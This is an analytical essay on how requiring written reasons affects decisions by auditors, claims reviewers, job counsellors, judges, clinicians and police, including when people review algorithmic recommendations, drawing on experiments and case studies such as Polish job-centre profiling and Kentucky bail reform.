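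The auditors first rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the client's explanation was to account for the discrepancy. They then learned whether their manager trusted the client, wanted an objective evaluation or was sceptical, and rated the likelihood again. They expected their manager to evaluate them, with consequences for pay and promotion, and to ask them for an explanation at a meeting a week later.

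| Manager's attitude | Analytical review, first rating | Analytical review, final rating | Purchasing controls, first rating | Purchasing controls, final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the client | 62.50 | 70.00 | 72.00 | 65.33 |
| Wants objectivity | 67.27 | 64.55 | 70.63 | 62.50 |
| Sceptical | 73.08 | 64.62 | 68.00 | 59.33 |

In the analytical review, auditors with a trusting manager became more willing to accept the client's explanation, and those with a sceptical manager became less willing. In the check of purchasing controls, all three groups became more doubtful by similar amounts. Duh and colleagues suggest the results differed because a structured task with clear guidelines leaves auditors less room to justify the answer their manager wants.

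The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. The changes in the two analytical review groups' ratings differed by about 16 points, but roughly two-thirds of that gap comes from differences in their first ratings, made before anyone knew the manager's attitude. Their final ratings were only five points apart, which could easily be chance (p = 0.134), although the difference became significant when the researchers adjusted for the first rating (p = 0.037). The groups had only 12 and 13 people, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

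The researchers also needed three attempts to make the managers' attitudes clear enough. Auditors in the first two trials did not reliably notice the difference, so the final version told them outright that the trusting manager was 80% likely to accept the client's explanation and the sceptical one only 10% likely. Real supervisors may be less explicit, although auditors have months to learn their preferences. The paper reports no ratings for auditors who had no manager to answer to, and neither case had a known right answer. The study therefore measured conformity and can't show whether accountability made auditors more or less accurate.

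If the structure of the task does matter, the result in the insurance example could depend on the criterion. A claims reviewer has little room to please a supervisor when applying "six weeks of physiotherapy", but plenty when deciding what is "medically necessary".

Supervisors don't always correct the problem. Hegazy and Kamareldawla report that Tan and Shankar (2010) found that supervisors who thought it important for subordinates to share their preferences rewarded agreement and focused less on how strong the justification was. Under such a supervisor, an auditor may do better by giving a weak reason for the favoured answer than a strong reason for another one.

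### Reasons as a defence

Auditors also write for people who may read their work years later, after a company has collapsed and its investors want to know why the audit missed the problem. McNellis, Sweeney and Dalton (2021), in *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality*, asked law students, standing in for legal professionals, to judge auditors after such a failure. They varied whether the auditors had investigated evidence that did not fit their conclusion, whether the auditors had documented this, and whether the rules required the documentation.

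When the rules did not require documentation, the students thought the audit better and the auditors less responsible for the failure if the auditors had done the work. Whether the auditors had documented it made no significant difference. When the rules required documentation, the students gave credit only for documented work. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

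Although the quality of the work was the same in both situations, making documentation compulsory led the students to value unrecorded work less. According to the abstract, a primary objective of the PCAOB's standard was to reduce auditors' exposure to lawsuits, but these results suggest that it would protect only the auditors who comply. The requirement may increase the risk for auditors who work carefully but don't document what they did.

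Practitioners already give similar advice. Writing from a lawyer's perspective in *Audit documentation*, Eckstein (2025) recommends that auditors assume "if it isn't written down, it didn't happen". She says that explanations produced after a dispute begins are worth much less than records made at the time. She also warns against carrying last year's papers forward, because a reader may infer that nobody really planned this year's audit. This advice could improve audits as well as protect auditors, since an auditor who has to describe this year's controls may discover that they have changed.

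Some of her other advice mainly concerns how the file will look. She suggests writing "debts do not appear to be irrecoverable" instead of "debts are reasonable", which may suggest that the auditor did not understand the test. An auditor can make that change without examining any debts. Peecher and others (2013), whom Hegazy and Kamareldawla quote, fear that auditors' current accountabilities encourage them to do just enough to avoid sanctions. If so, inspectors could see better files each year without any improvement in the audits.

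### Documenting judgments made with AI tools

Audit firms now use AI to search accounts for suspicious entries, summarise documents and draft working papers. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its first guidance on the subject, alongside a review of how the six largest firms certify new technology for use in audits (FRC, 2025).

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) divides the documentation between the firm and the audit team. The firm keeps a central record of how a tool works, how the firm tested it and how staff should guard against automation bias. For a tool that performs part of the audit, the team's file may record what the tool does, which version the team used, why it was suitable and how its output contributed to the judgment. The last item is the closest to a written reason, because a copy of the output would not show how the auditor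 used it.

The guidance gives an example of what a good reason might contain. A hypothetical firm uses AI to find unusual journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. The tool flags some entries because their values are uncommon for their description, but the audit team finds that the values are correct. The team realises that similar entries the tool did not flag may be the odd ones, investigates them and discovers that someone has recorded the wrong descriptions. It documents why it believes none of the entries is fraudulent and why the problem is limited to these entries, an explanation it could hardly have written from the tool's output alone.

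The guidance is not prescriptive, and it warns that too much documentation can take time from work that would improve the audit more. The experiment with component memos is another reason for caution, because the auditors who documented the most were the least accurate.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers tools that generate text or carry out several steps with some independence. It says reviewers of AI output should apply professional scepticism and be aware of automation bias. They may also form their own view to compare with the output, for example by reading the source of a summary or listing the client's risks themselves. The FRC leaves the extent of the review to professional judgment. An auditor who lists the risks only after reading the tool's list may find it hard to think of different ones.

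In one FRC example, an auditor uses AI to summarise a client's board minutes and point out the most relevant parts. The auditor documents that they used the tool to focus the review, and how its output affected any further work and the conclusions about the minutes. An inspector can then see what the auditor did with the passages the tool selected. The inspector may learn little about an important passage the tool left out, because the auditor can't explain ignoring something they never saw. The tool is designed to reduce that risk, partly through an instruction to include a matter if its relevance is uncertain.

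The 2025 guidance is less strict about tools that do not themselves perform audit procedures, and it lists tools that write first drafts of working papers as a possible example. A team may not need to mention such a tool if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without knowing about it. A supervisor could therefore read a well-argued justification without knowing that software had drafted it. The justification would then be weaker evidence of the auditor's own thinking, even if every fact in it were correct.

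ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, welcomed the FRC's first guidance on AI in audit but wanted further clarity (*FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit*, 2025). The regulator's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that accountability for the use of AI tools and the quality of audits remains unchanged, though the amount of human checking may still fall. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that an FRC official acknowledged that the level of review the regulator now expects could look very different within a few years.

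## What changes when the reason is written beside a machine's recommendation?

The auditors in most of those experiments had to build an argument from the evidence. A claims reviewer who opens a file and sees a score of 0.91 beside the words "no physiotherapy on file" already has an answer and most of a reason for it. Having to write a reason may help that reviewer less. It may also matter more whether the rule requires a reason for every determination or only for an override.

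Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, compared people who had to justify every decision with people who had to justify none. They also tested requiring people to justify disagreeing with a decision aid, a tool that advises on the answer.

People without an aid performed better when they had to justify every decision. For people with an aid, the same requirement neither improved performance nor increased agreement with the aid. Having to justify only disagreements with the aid increased agreement in every condition the researchers tested. It may also have led to better performance than having to justify every decision, but the researchers report partial support for this.

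Two things could explain why the benefit of unconditional justification would disappear once people have an aid. First, the aid and the written reason may correct the same fault. Organisations use decision aids to make judgments more consistent, and having to explain every judgment may also make people more consistent, so the second measure adds little. Second, the aid may supply the reason, so the insurance reviewer can type "no physiotherapy on file" without opening any documents.

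Jones and colleagues regarded the rise in agreement as useful. They suggested that organisations wanting a decision aid to have more influence could require reasons for disagreement, either as an inexpensive management policy or as a software feature. An insurer that adopts this rule to guard against automation bias would therefore be using a method that the researchers recommended for increasing deference.

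### When more agreement is an improvement

More agreement improves decisions only if the recommendations people stop overriding are correct. Suppose an insurer's software makes recommendations on 100 claims and gets ten wrong. A reviewer overrides 12 of the recommendations, correcting seven errors but introducing five new ones. The insurer then requires a reason for each override, and the reviewer overrides only six.

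| | Software's errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong determinations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule (12 overrides) | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| After, if the reviewer mostly drops bad overrides | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| After, if the reviewer mostly drops good overrides | 1 | 5 | 14 |

Agreement rises from 88% to 94% in both cases, so a manager who tracks only the override rate can't tell whether errors have halved or greatly increased. In the last row, the reviewer does worse than the software would have done alone.

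Some people override algorithms badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. When these judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. A rule that discouraged overrides would probably make decisions in such a court more accurate, but it would also discourage the 10% of judges whose overrides did at least as well as the algorithm. An organisation therefore needs to know how good its own staff's overrides are before deciding whether to discourage them.

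### How a one-sided rule changes the incentive

A dislike of extra work is enough to explain why people agree more when only disagreement requires a reason. Suppose a reviewer believes the recommendation is wrong with probability *q*. Overriding it rather than accepting it leaves the reviewer better off by *b* if it is wrong and worse off by *b* if it is right. Here *b* is the reviewer's own stake in the decision, such as professional pride or the wish to avoid a complaint. Writing a reason takes time and trouble, which leaves the reviewer worse off by *c*.

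If only overrides need a reason, the reviewer gains by overriding when

qb − (1 − q)b > c, or (2q − 1)b > c

which means that *q* must be greater than ½ + c/2b. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the three possible rules give these thresholds:

| Determinations that need a reason | The reviewer overrides when | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | (2q − 1)b > c | q > 0.7 |
| All of them | (2q − 1)b > 0 | q > 0.5 |
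| Acceptances only | (2q − 1)b > −c | q > 0.3 |

When only overrides need a reason, a reviewer who thinks a denial is 60% likely to be wrong expects to gain 2 by overriding it but lose 4 by writing the reason. They therefore deny a claim that they believe the insurer should probably pay. When only acceptances need a reason, a reviewer who thinks the recommendation is 65% likely to be right expects to lose 3 by overriding it but save 4 by not writing a reason, so they override it. If every determination needs a reason, the reviewer has to write one either way, so the effort of writing doesn't affect their choice.

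The first rule changes only decisions where *q* is between 0.5 and 0.7. If reviewers judge their own doubts well, the software is wrong in most of these cases, so the rule adds errors. If they are too quick to think the software is wrong, as the bail judges seem to have been, it may be right in most of them, in which case the rule removes errors.

The thresholds depend heavily on how much the reviewer cares about mistakes. A patient can lose a great deal from a wrong denial while the reviewer loses almost nothing. If *b* falls from 10 to 5, the threshold under the first rule rises to 0.9, and if *b* is no larger than *c*, the reviewer never overrides, even when certain that the software is wrong. If *b* rises to 40, the threshold falls to 0.55. A supervisor who checks determinations and attaches consequences to mistakes can offset much of the distortion, but only if those checks include accepted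 recommendations. Under the first rule, a supervisor who reads just the written reasons will question only the people who overrode the software, which discourages overriding even more.

A rule based on the outcome works differently. Suppose the insurer requires a reason for every refusal, whatever the software recommends. The reviewer then needs a reason both to accept a recommended denial and to override a recommended payment. By the same arithmetic, they pay the claim in either case if they think it is more than 30% likely to be valid. The rule makes reviewers more willing to pay but gives the software's recommendation no advantage, which may suit an insurer that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment.

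### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that a wrong override and a wrong acceptance hurt the decider equally. In practice, someone who followed the software can often blame it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that this is consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

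Suppose that overriding a correct recommendation costs the reviewer 20 instead of 10, because nobody else can share the blame. The reviewer then overrides only when

10q − 20(1 − q) > c

Even without any writing, *q* must now exceed about 0.67, or 0.8 if overrides need a reason that costs 4. Requiring a reason for every determination would only bring the threshold back down to about 0.67.

Reasons for accepting may also be easier to write, because the reviewer can copy them from the recommendation but has to search the file for a reason to override. A rule that requires reasons for both choices can therefore still favour the software. If the effort of writing a reason is 1 for accepting and 4 for overriding, with the original stakes of 10, the threshold for overriding under unconditional justification is 0.65 rather than 0.5.

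Perhaps the most important simplification is that *q* stays fixed. The reviewer who thinks a denial is 60% likely to be wrong might open the file to look for a reason, find the physiotherapist's letter on page nine and become almost certain. The requirement would then have led to a correct and well-supported override. This could explain why Jones and colleagues found some sign of better performance when people had to justify disagreement. However, a rule that requires reasons only for disagreement helps only reviewers who already have doubts. Automation bias does the most harm when reviewers trust the score, and a reviewer who puts the chance of an error at 5% has no override to justify, so the rule gives them no reason to open the file.

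Real decision-makers have other options, such as passing a difficult case to a colleague, and few of them calculate probabilities. The model is useful for predicting which way a rule will push people, but its thresholds depend on invented numbers.

### One-sided rules in practice

The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its report, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers the residence rights of EU citizens.

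The tool also gives officials less time to correct a hasty decision if they accepted the recommendation than if they rejected it. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs may rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them is so much less work. It gives no figures on how often they do.

The Home Office describes the tool more modestly. It told the ICO, the UK's information rights regulator, that the software recommends a possible next immigration action to consider, which saves staff from searching for it. If so, accepting a recommendation may mean only that an official starts looking at a case. A missing reason would then be less serious, provided that someone explains the decision that follows.

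Lawyers for some of the migrants said, in a statement that accompanied a complaint by Privacy International, that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons, and that the tool plays a part in decisions about people in immigration detention. One would expect acceptances without reasons if officials have to give reasons only for rejections. A migrant who wants to challenge an accepted recommendation may then find no explanation of why the official accepted it.

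In 2014, Poland introduced software in its job centres that sorted unemployed people into three groups by "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the system in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software used 24 answers, eight from existing records and 16 that a counsellor entered after an interview. The resulting score determined what help a person could apply for. The third group, about a third of the total, had no access to most programmes and could not appeal.

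Counsellors could change the group that the software chose, but they were supposed to type a justification, and they saw a green warning that the system registered every change. They changed only 0.58% of the results, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say that counsellors were reluctant partly because the justification took time and could attract scrutiny from the ministry. In the model's terms, *c* included the risk of having to defend the change as well as the effort of typing.

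AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar override rate of just under one in 100. It says staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Requiring a reason for every result would have removed the imbalance, but even a one-minute explanation would have made a four-minute interview a quarter longer.

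According to AlgorithmWatch, an official evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The 0.58% override rate therefore does not show that staff thought the software was right, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of accuracy.

The rate may also understate how often counsellors influenced the result. They asked open questions and then had to fit the replies into a fixed list of 22 obstacles to finding work, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or "lack of job search skills", depending on what she thought the underlying problem was. A counsellor who disagreed with a likely result could enter different answers and avoid the justification box. An auditor would then find no override or written reason, and the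 form would appear to support the score.

This matters for accountability as well as accuracy. At the reported rate, 58 of every 10,000 results would be changed and need an explanation, while the other 9,942 would have no justification from anyone. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after a constitutional court ruling and criticism from campaigners and auditors.

Requiring judges to explain overrides doesn't always keep them rare, as bail decisions in Kentucky show. In 2011, the state made judges consider a risk assessment before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. For defendants with a low or moderate risk, the law set a default of immediate release without a secured financial bond. Judges could depart from the recommendation but had to give a reason, according to the *Kentucky Law Journal* article *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*

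Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it for more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. If all of them had followed it, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it fell below its pre-reform level.

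The difference from Poland probably has a lot to do with the consequences. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky had no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalties for ignoring them, so a judge risked little by overriding a recommendation and explaining why. Following the recommendation could be much riskier. Stevenson and Doleac point out that Kentucky elects its judges, and that voters are thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless.

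For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge gains 30 by setting bail when release would have been a mistake, loses 5 by setting it needlessly, and loses 1 by having to give a reason. The judge will override the default whenever the chance that release is a mistake exceeds about 17%. Having to explain an override can therefore matter little to a judge who strongly fears blame. The Polish counsellors, by contrast, had little to gain from an override and good reason to worry about having to defend it.

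Having to give reasons did not prevent racial disparities in these decisions either. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* reports that, after the reform, Black defendants rated moderate risk were less likely to be released than white defendants with the same rating, a disparity that was not observable before. The Intercept cites a 2019 study which found that judges were more likely to override moderate scores to set cash bail for Black defendants. Such a pattern is hard to see in one judge's explanation of one case, so finding it requires comparing many overrides.

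Neither case isolates the effect of the rule. Poland introduced the profiling and the justification box together, and Kentucky changed the assessment and the default in the same reform. No comparable group of counsellors or judges used the same tool without having to give reasons. The rates show that overrides can be very rare or very common under a one-sided rule, so a manager can't predict the override rate from the rule alone.

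Closer public attention doesn't necessarily help judges use algorithmic recommendations more effectively. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

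### Experiments on effort and deference

Earlier attempts to reduce automation bias often relied on briefing people beforehand. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to choose suitable job applicants using a dashboard that summarised and assessed each one. They told some participants that the system could make errors, told others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. Participants who were warned about errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but to the researchers' surprise, those who were told they were responsible did not.

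The difference in checking mattered because more checking was associated with better choices of applicant. It suggests that a notice above a reason box saying "You are responsible for this decision" may achieve less than one describing the software's known mistakes. However, telling people they are responsible is much weaker than making them explain a decision to someone, which the experiment did not test.

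In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra work more directly, with 2,784 participants. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and said whether the figure above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had prepared all the figures themselves to control the errors.

Half of the participants could just mark a figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the right one. This resembles a rule that requires reasons only for disagreement, because the extra work applied only to rejecting a suggestion. Accepting one took a single click in both groups. Beck and colleagues give a required justification as another example of this kind of burden. Survey researchers have long known that people learn which answers create more work and give them less often.

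The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong and three were right. Participants who had to enter a correct figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the model predicts, but also more of the right ones. Overall, they were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, their attitudes to AI and the time they spent.

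In the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, the extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the machine's suggestions but did not make their decisions less accurate overall. The abstract makes this result sound more alarming because it mentions the wrong suggestions that people accepted but not the correct ones that they left alone. An insurer might still object to the change if wrongly accepting a denial does more harm than wrongly overriding one.

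Entering a number also differs from writing a reason. Participants had to find the correct number in the table, which could show them that their objection was mistaken, whereas a reviewer can write "clinical judgment" without looking anything up. But a good reason takes much longer to write than a number, and participants did not have to defend their numbers to a supervisor, so the deterrent in a real office could be stronger.

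The model predicts that people with more at stake should mind the extra work less. Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a 75p bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and this made no meaningful difference. But for someone with a 10% chance of winning, the bonus was worth only 7.5p on average, and participants already received £1.95 for the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a wrong decision affected someone's job.

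Participants' attitudes mattered more than the bonus. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. People who liked AI accepted more incorrect suggestions. Requiring reasons only for disagreement might therefore help in an office of sceptics by preventing some needless overrides. It might do harm where most people trust the software.

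The type of error mattered too. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. Requiring a reason can encourage reviewers to look for a missing letter, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to judge when a scan is medically necessary. Reviewers who don't recognise an error will accept the recommendation, and if they have to explain only their disagreements, they will never write the explanation that might have revealed their misunderstanding to a supervisor.

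People may also defer more to some recommendations than to others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. The experts could then revise the score, and the researchers measured how far their revision was from an objective rating.

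When the original score was too harsh, the experts' marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they believed an AI had produced that score. When the score was too lenient, this belief made no detectable difference. The experts attributed more ability and responsibility to the algorithm when it was harsh, and in the researchers' analysis this explained more than half of the effect.

Goulas and colleagues did not vary whether the experts had to give reasons, and marking schoolwork differs greatly from reviewing insurance claims. But if claims reviewers respond similarly, they will already find it harder to correct a wrongful denial than a wrongful approval. Requiring reasons only for overrides would then add paperwork to the corrections that patients need most. Requiring reasons for denials would instead add work for reviewers who want to deny a claim, whether or not the software agrees.

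## What happened when doctors, police officers and judges had to write reasons?

Between late 2011 and early 2014, software at some practices in Boston and Los Angeles prompted clinicians for a written reason when they prescribed an antibiotic for a cold, but not when they didn't prescribe one. This is much like requiring claims reviewers to explain only their denials. Researchers chose at random which practices had this rule and compared them with practices that didn't, so the study is some of the best evidence on written reasons in ordinary work.

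### Antibiotics for colds and flu

Viruses cause most respiratory infections in adults, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses, but clinicians often prescribe them anyway. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) set out the plan for the trial in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. They note that these infections account for about 10% of outpatient visits in the United States and 44% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions. Earlier campaigns had mostly taught clinicians the guidelines, with modest results. The researchers suspected that many clinicians already knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics because they felt pressure from patients.

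Their prompt worked like this:

1. The clinician orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, such as a common cold, acute bronchitis or flu.
2. An alert appears with a short reminder of what the guideline says about that diagnosis.
3. A clinician who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason. The software offers no ready-made reasons to choose from.
4. The alert explains that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it.
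5. If the clinician types nothing, the software adds a default line to the record: "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given."

A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write a reason, and the default line did not appear. The researchers also switched the alert off for patients with certain other conditions, because the guidelines were less likely to suit those patients.

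Clinicians could leave this field empty and still prescribe, so it was not strictly mandatory. An empty field put an embarrassing sentence in the record, though, which at least made the missing reason visible. A mandatory field that accepts any stock phrase can hide the lack of a real reason.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested the prompt for 18 months in 47 practices with 248 clinicians. They also tested an on-screen list of other treatments, and emails comparing clinicians with the colleagues who prescribed least. Clinicians outside the best tenth received the message "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." Each practice received none, one, two or all three of these measures.

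| | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | At month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control practices | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| List of other treatments | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The prompt therefore prevented about seven unnecessary prescriptions for every 100 of these visits. Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices, where clinicians had studied the guidelines and agreed to let researchers analyse their prescribing. Without those practices, a health service could easily have credited the prompt with the whole 18-point fall.

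Typing a reason was only one part of the prompt, and the trial tested all the parts together. Persell and colleagues expected clinicians to take the reminder as a sign that prescribing broke professional standards, and to care what their colleagues would think. They also saw the prompt as a change of default. Not prescribing now took less effort, and people tend to regret a bad outcome more if they acted than if they did nothing. Any of these effects could explain the result. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, put the prompt in the same category as placing hand sanitiser at eye level, because both change how much effort an option takes.

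The list of other treatments also interrupted clinicians before they finished prescribing, but without requiring a reason. Its effect was 5 points, close to the 7 points for the written justification, but was not statistically significant. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the trial can't establish whether writing a reason works better than an interruption alone. The results also don't show how good the reasons were. Some clinicians may have typed nonsense, as some do in other medical override boxes, and still prescribed less often.

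**A pilot with no clear effect.** Much the same team had tried the three measures on 28 clinicians at one Chicago practice. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports that the justification prompt made no significant difference. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians who had the prompt and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who did not. After adjustment for earlier prescribing habits, the estimated odds of a prescription with the prompt were 0.98 times the odds without it.

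That estimate is very imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them. The clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions in the intervention year, so the effect of any measure would have been hard to detect. The pilot is therefore weak evidence against the larger trial's findings.

The pilot is more informative about the effect of being watched. Prescribing fell steeply among participating clinicians, with or without the prompt, but only from 35.3% to 28.6% among ten doctors at the same practice who did not take part. In the pilot report, Persell and colleagues suggest an observer effect, in which clinicians prescribed less because they knew their prescribing was being studied. The doctors who did not take part may have cared less about the issue to begin with, although their prescribing had not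 differed significantly from the participants' the year before. If the suggestion is right, being observed caused much of the reduction that written reasons were meant to produce.

Clinicians in the pilot could have avoided the prompt by recording sinusitis instead of a cold, much as Polish job counsellors could enter different answers instead of explaining a change to the result. That would have reduced the share of visits with a diagnosis that counted towards the main outcome measure, but the share rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%, so there was no sign that clinicians were changing diagnoses to avoid the prompt.

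Prescribing less can also harm someone who turns out to have a bacterial infection. A doctor reviewed the patients who came back with such an infection within 30 days, without knowing which measures their clinicians had received. In eight cases an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped, and none of those patients died or had a long hospital stay. The cases were spread evenly across the groups.

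The effect faded after the prompts stopped. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the practices from the large trial for another 12 months. Their figures are reported in *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used the justification prompt, while it kept falling in control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

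Clinicians who had received the comparison emails also prescribed more once the emails stopped, but only slightly, from 4.8% to 6.3%, and they still did significantly better than the controls. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts vanished from their screens, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. Months of justifying prescriptions apparently did not form a habit. This fits the bug experiments, in which explaining some judgments did not improve later ones. Employers would probably have to keep such a prompt running to keep its benefit.

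The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Wang and Groene screened 6,439 publications up to September 2019 and found only two tests of this kind of prompt, the pilot and the large trial. Their review includes one related experiment, in which doctors received a list of patients who qualified for cholesterol-lowering statins. The doctors had to choose whether to prescribe and give a justification. Prescribing rose by 4.1 points compared with usual care, but the rise was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.8 to 13.1). When the researchers added a comparison with colleagues, the rise was 5.8 points and statistically significant. This experiment doesn't settle much either, because the doctors used the list for only two months.

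### Police stops in New York

Officers in New York already had to write down why they stopped people. In March 2013 the police department changed who received the explanation.

Under "stop, question and frisk", officers briefly detained people they suspected of a crime and sometimes searched them. They made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011. Between 2008 and 2012, nearly 90% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers recorded each stop on a form made up of tick boxes and short fields. They were also supposed to describe the stop in their notebooks, but did not have to submit those notes with the form.

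On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their written reasons for each stop and give them to a supervisor after every shift. The day before, lawyers in a class action over the stops had asked for a narrative section on the form, a change they had sought for ten years. The chief testified that the timing was a coincidence, while the lead lawyer called it "gamesmanship". Either way, the order is useful to study because officers had little chance to change their habits in advance.

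In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo used the department's records from 2008 to 2015 to study about 830,000 stops in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops. Most of the weapons were knives, and officers found a gun in fewer than 12% of the stops that turned up a weapon.

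His method, an *interrupted time series*, estimates the trend before and after a known date and measures any jump between the two. The jump is good evidence of an effect if nothing else relevant changed that day. Monthly figures would mix the effect of the order with the effects of other events that month, including the trial, but the police recorded the date of every stop.

The size of the jump depends on how the model treats the trend:

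| Trend before and after the order | Rise in the share of stops that found a weapon, in points | Rise after adjusting for the season, the weekday and the previous day's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple averages) | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Straight line | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Cubic curve | 1.3 | 1.0 |

All eight estimates are statistically significant. The 5.1 estimate probably overstates the order's immediate effect, because it compares all the earlier years with all the later ones and so includes the effects of anything else that changed up to 2015. The more flexible models give less weight to distant years. Even a one-point rise would be substantial, because it would increase the original rate by more than a quarter.

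The rate rose because officers stopped fewer people, not because they found more weapons. Mummolo's estimates of the immediate drop range from about 30 to 120 weapon stops a day, though the three smallest are not statistically significant. The number of stops that produced a weapon did not detectably change on the day of the order, but most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a loss of two or three weapons a day. Weapon finds fell in later years, after the city had lost the class action and changed its mayor and police commissioner, and Mummolo can't tell whether the order contributed.

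Making fewer stops does not automatically make them more accurate. Weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, perhaps because supervisors were demanding fewer, but the share that found a weapon had stayed roughly the same. After the order, officers seem to have selectively dropped the stops least likely to find a weapon. Violent crime did not noticeably increase, and weekly homicides stayed at or below their usual range.

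Mummolo interviewed six officers by phone about two years later. "They're really watching us now," one recalled thinking. Another said that supervisors used to read the notes only after a complaint or for a court case, but now read them even without an allegation. These accounts explain why a photocopy might matter when the notebook had not. But six officers can't represent a force of more than 30,000, and they did not all agree. The officers also described what they believed supervisors were doing, so the interviews don't establish how closely supervisors read the notes.

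The reader may not have produced the whole effect. Lawyers in the class action argued that audits had found officers often failing to record the details of stops in their notebooks. Some officers may therefore have written proper reasons for the first time in March 2013, when the order also gave them a reader.

Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in how often stops produced a weapon. He found some signs that accuracy improved more in areas with a higher share of white residents and in stops of white suspects, but these estimates became very imprecise when he used only data from around the date of the order. As with the bail judges in Kentucky, a supervisor could not see such a pattern in the account of a single stop.

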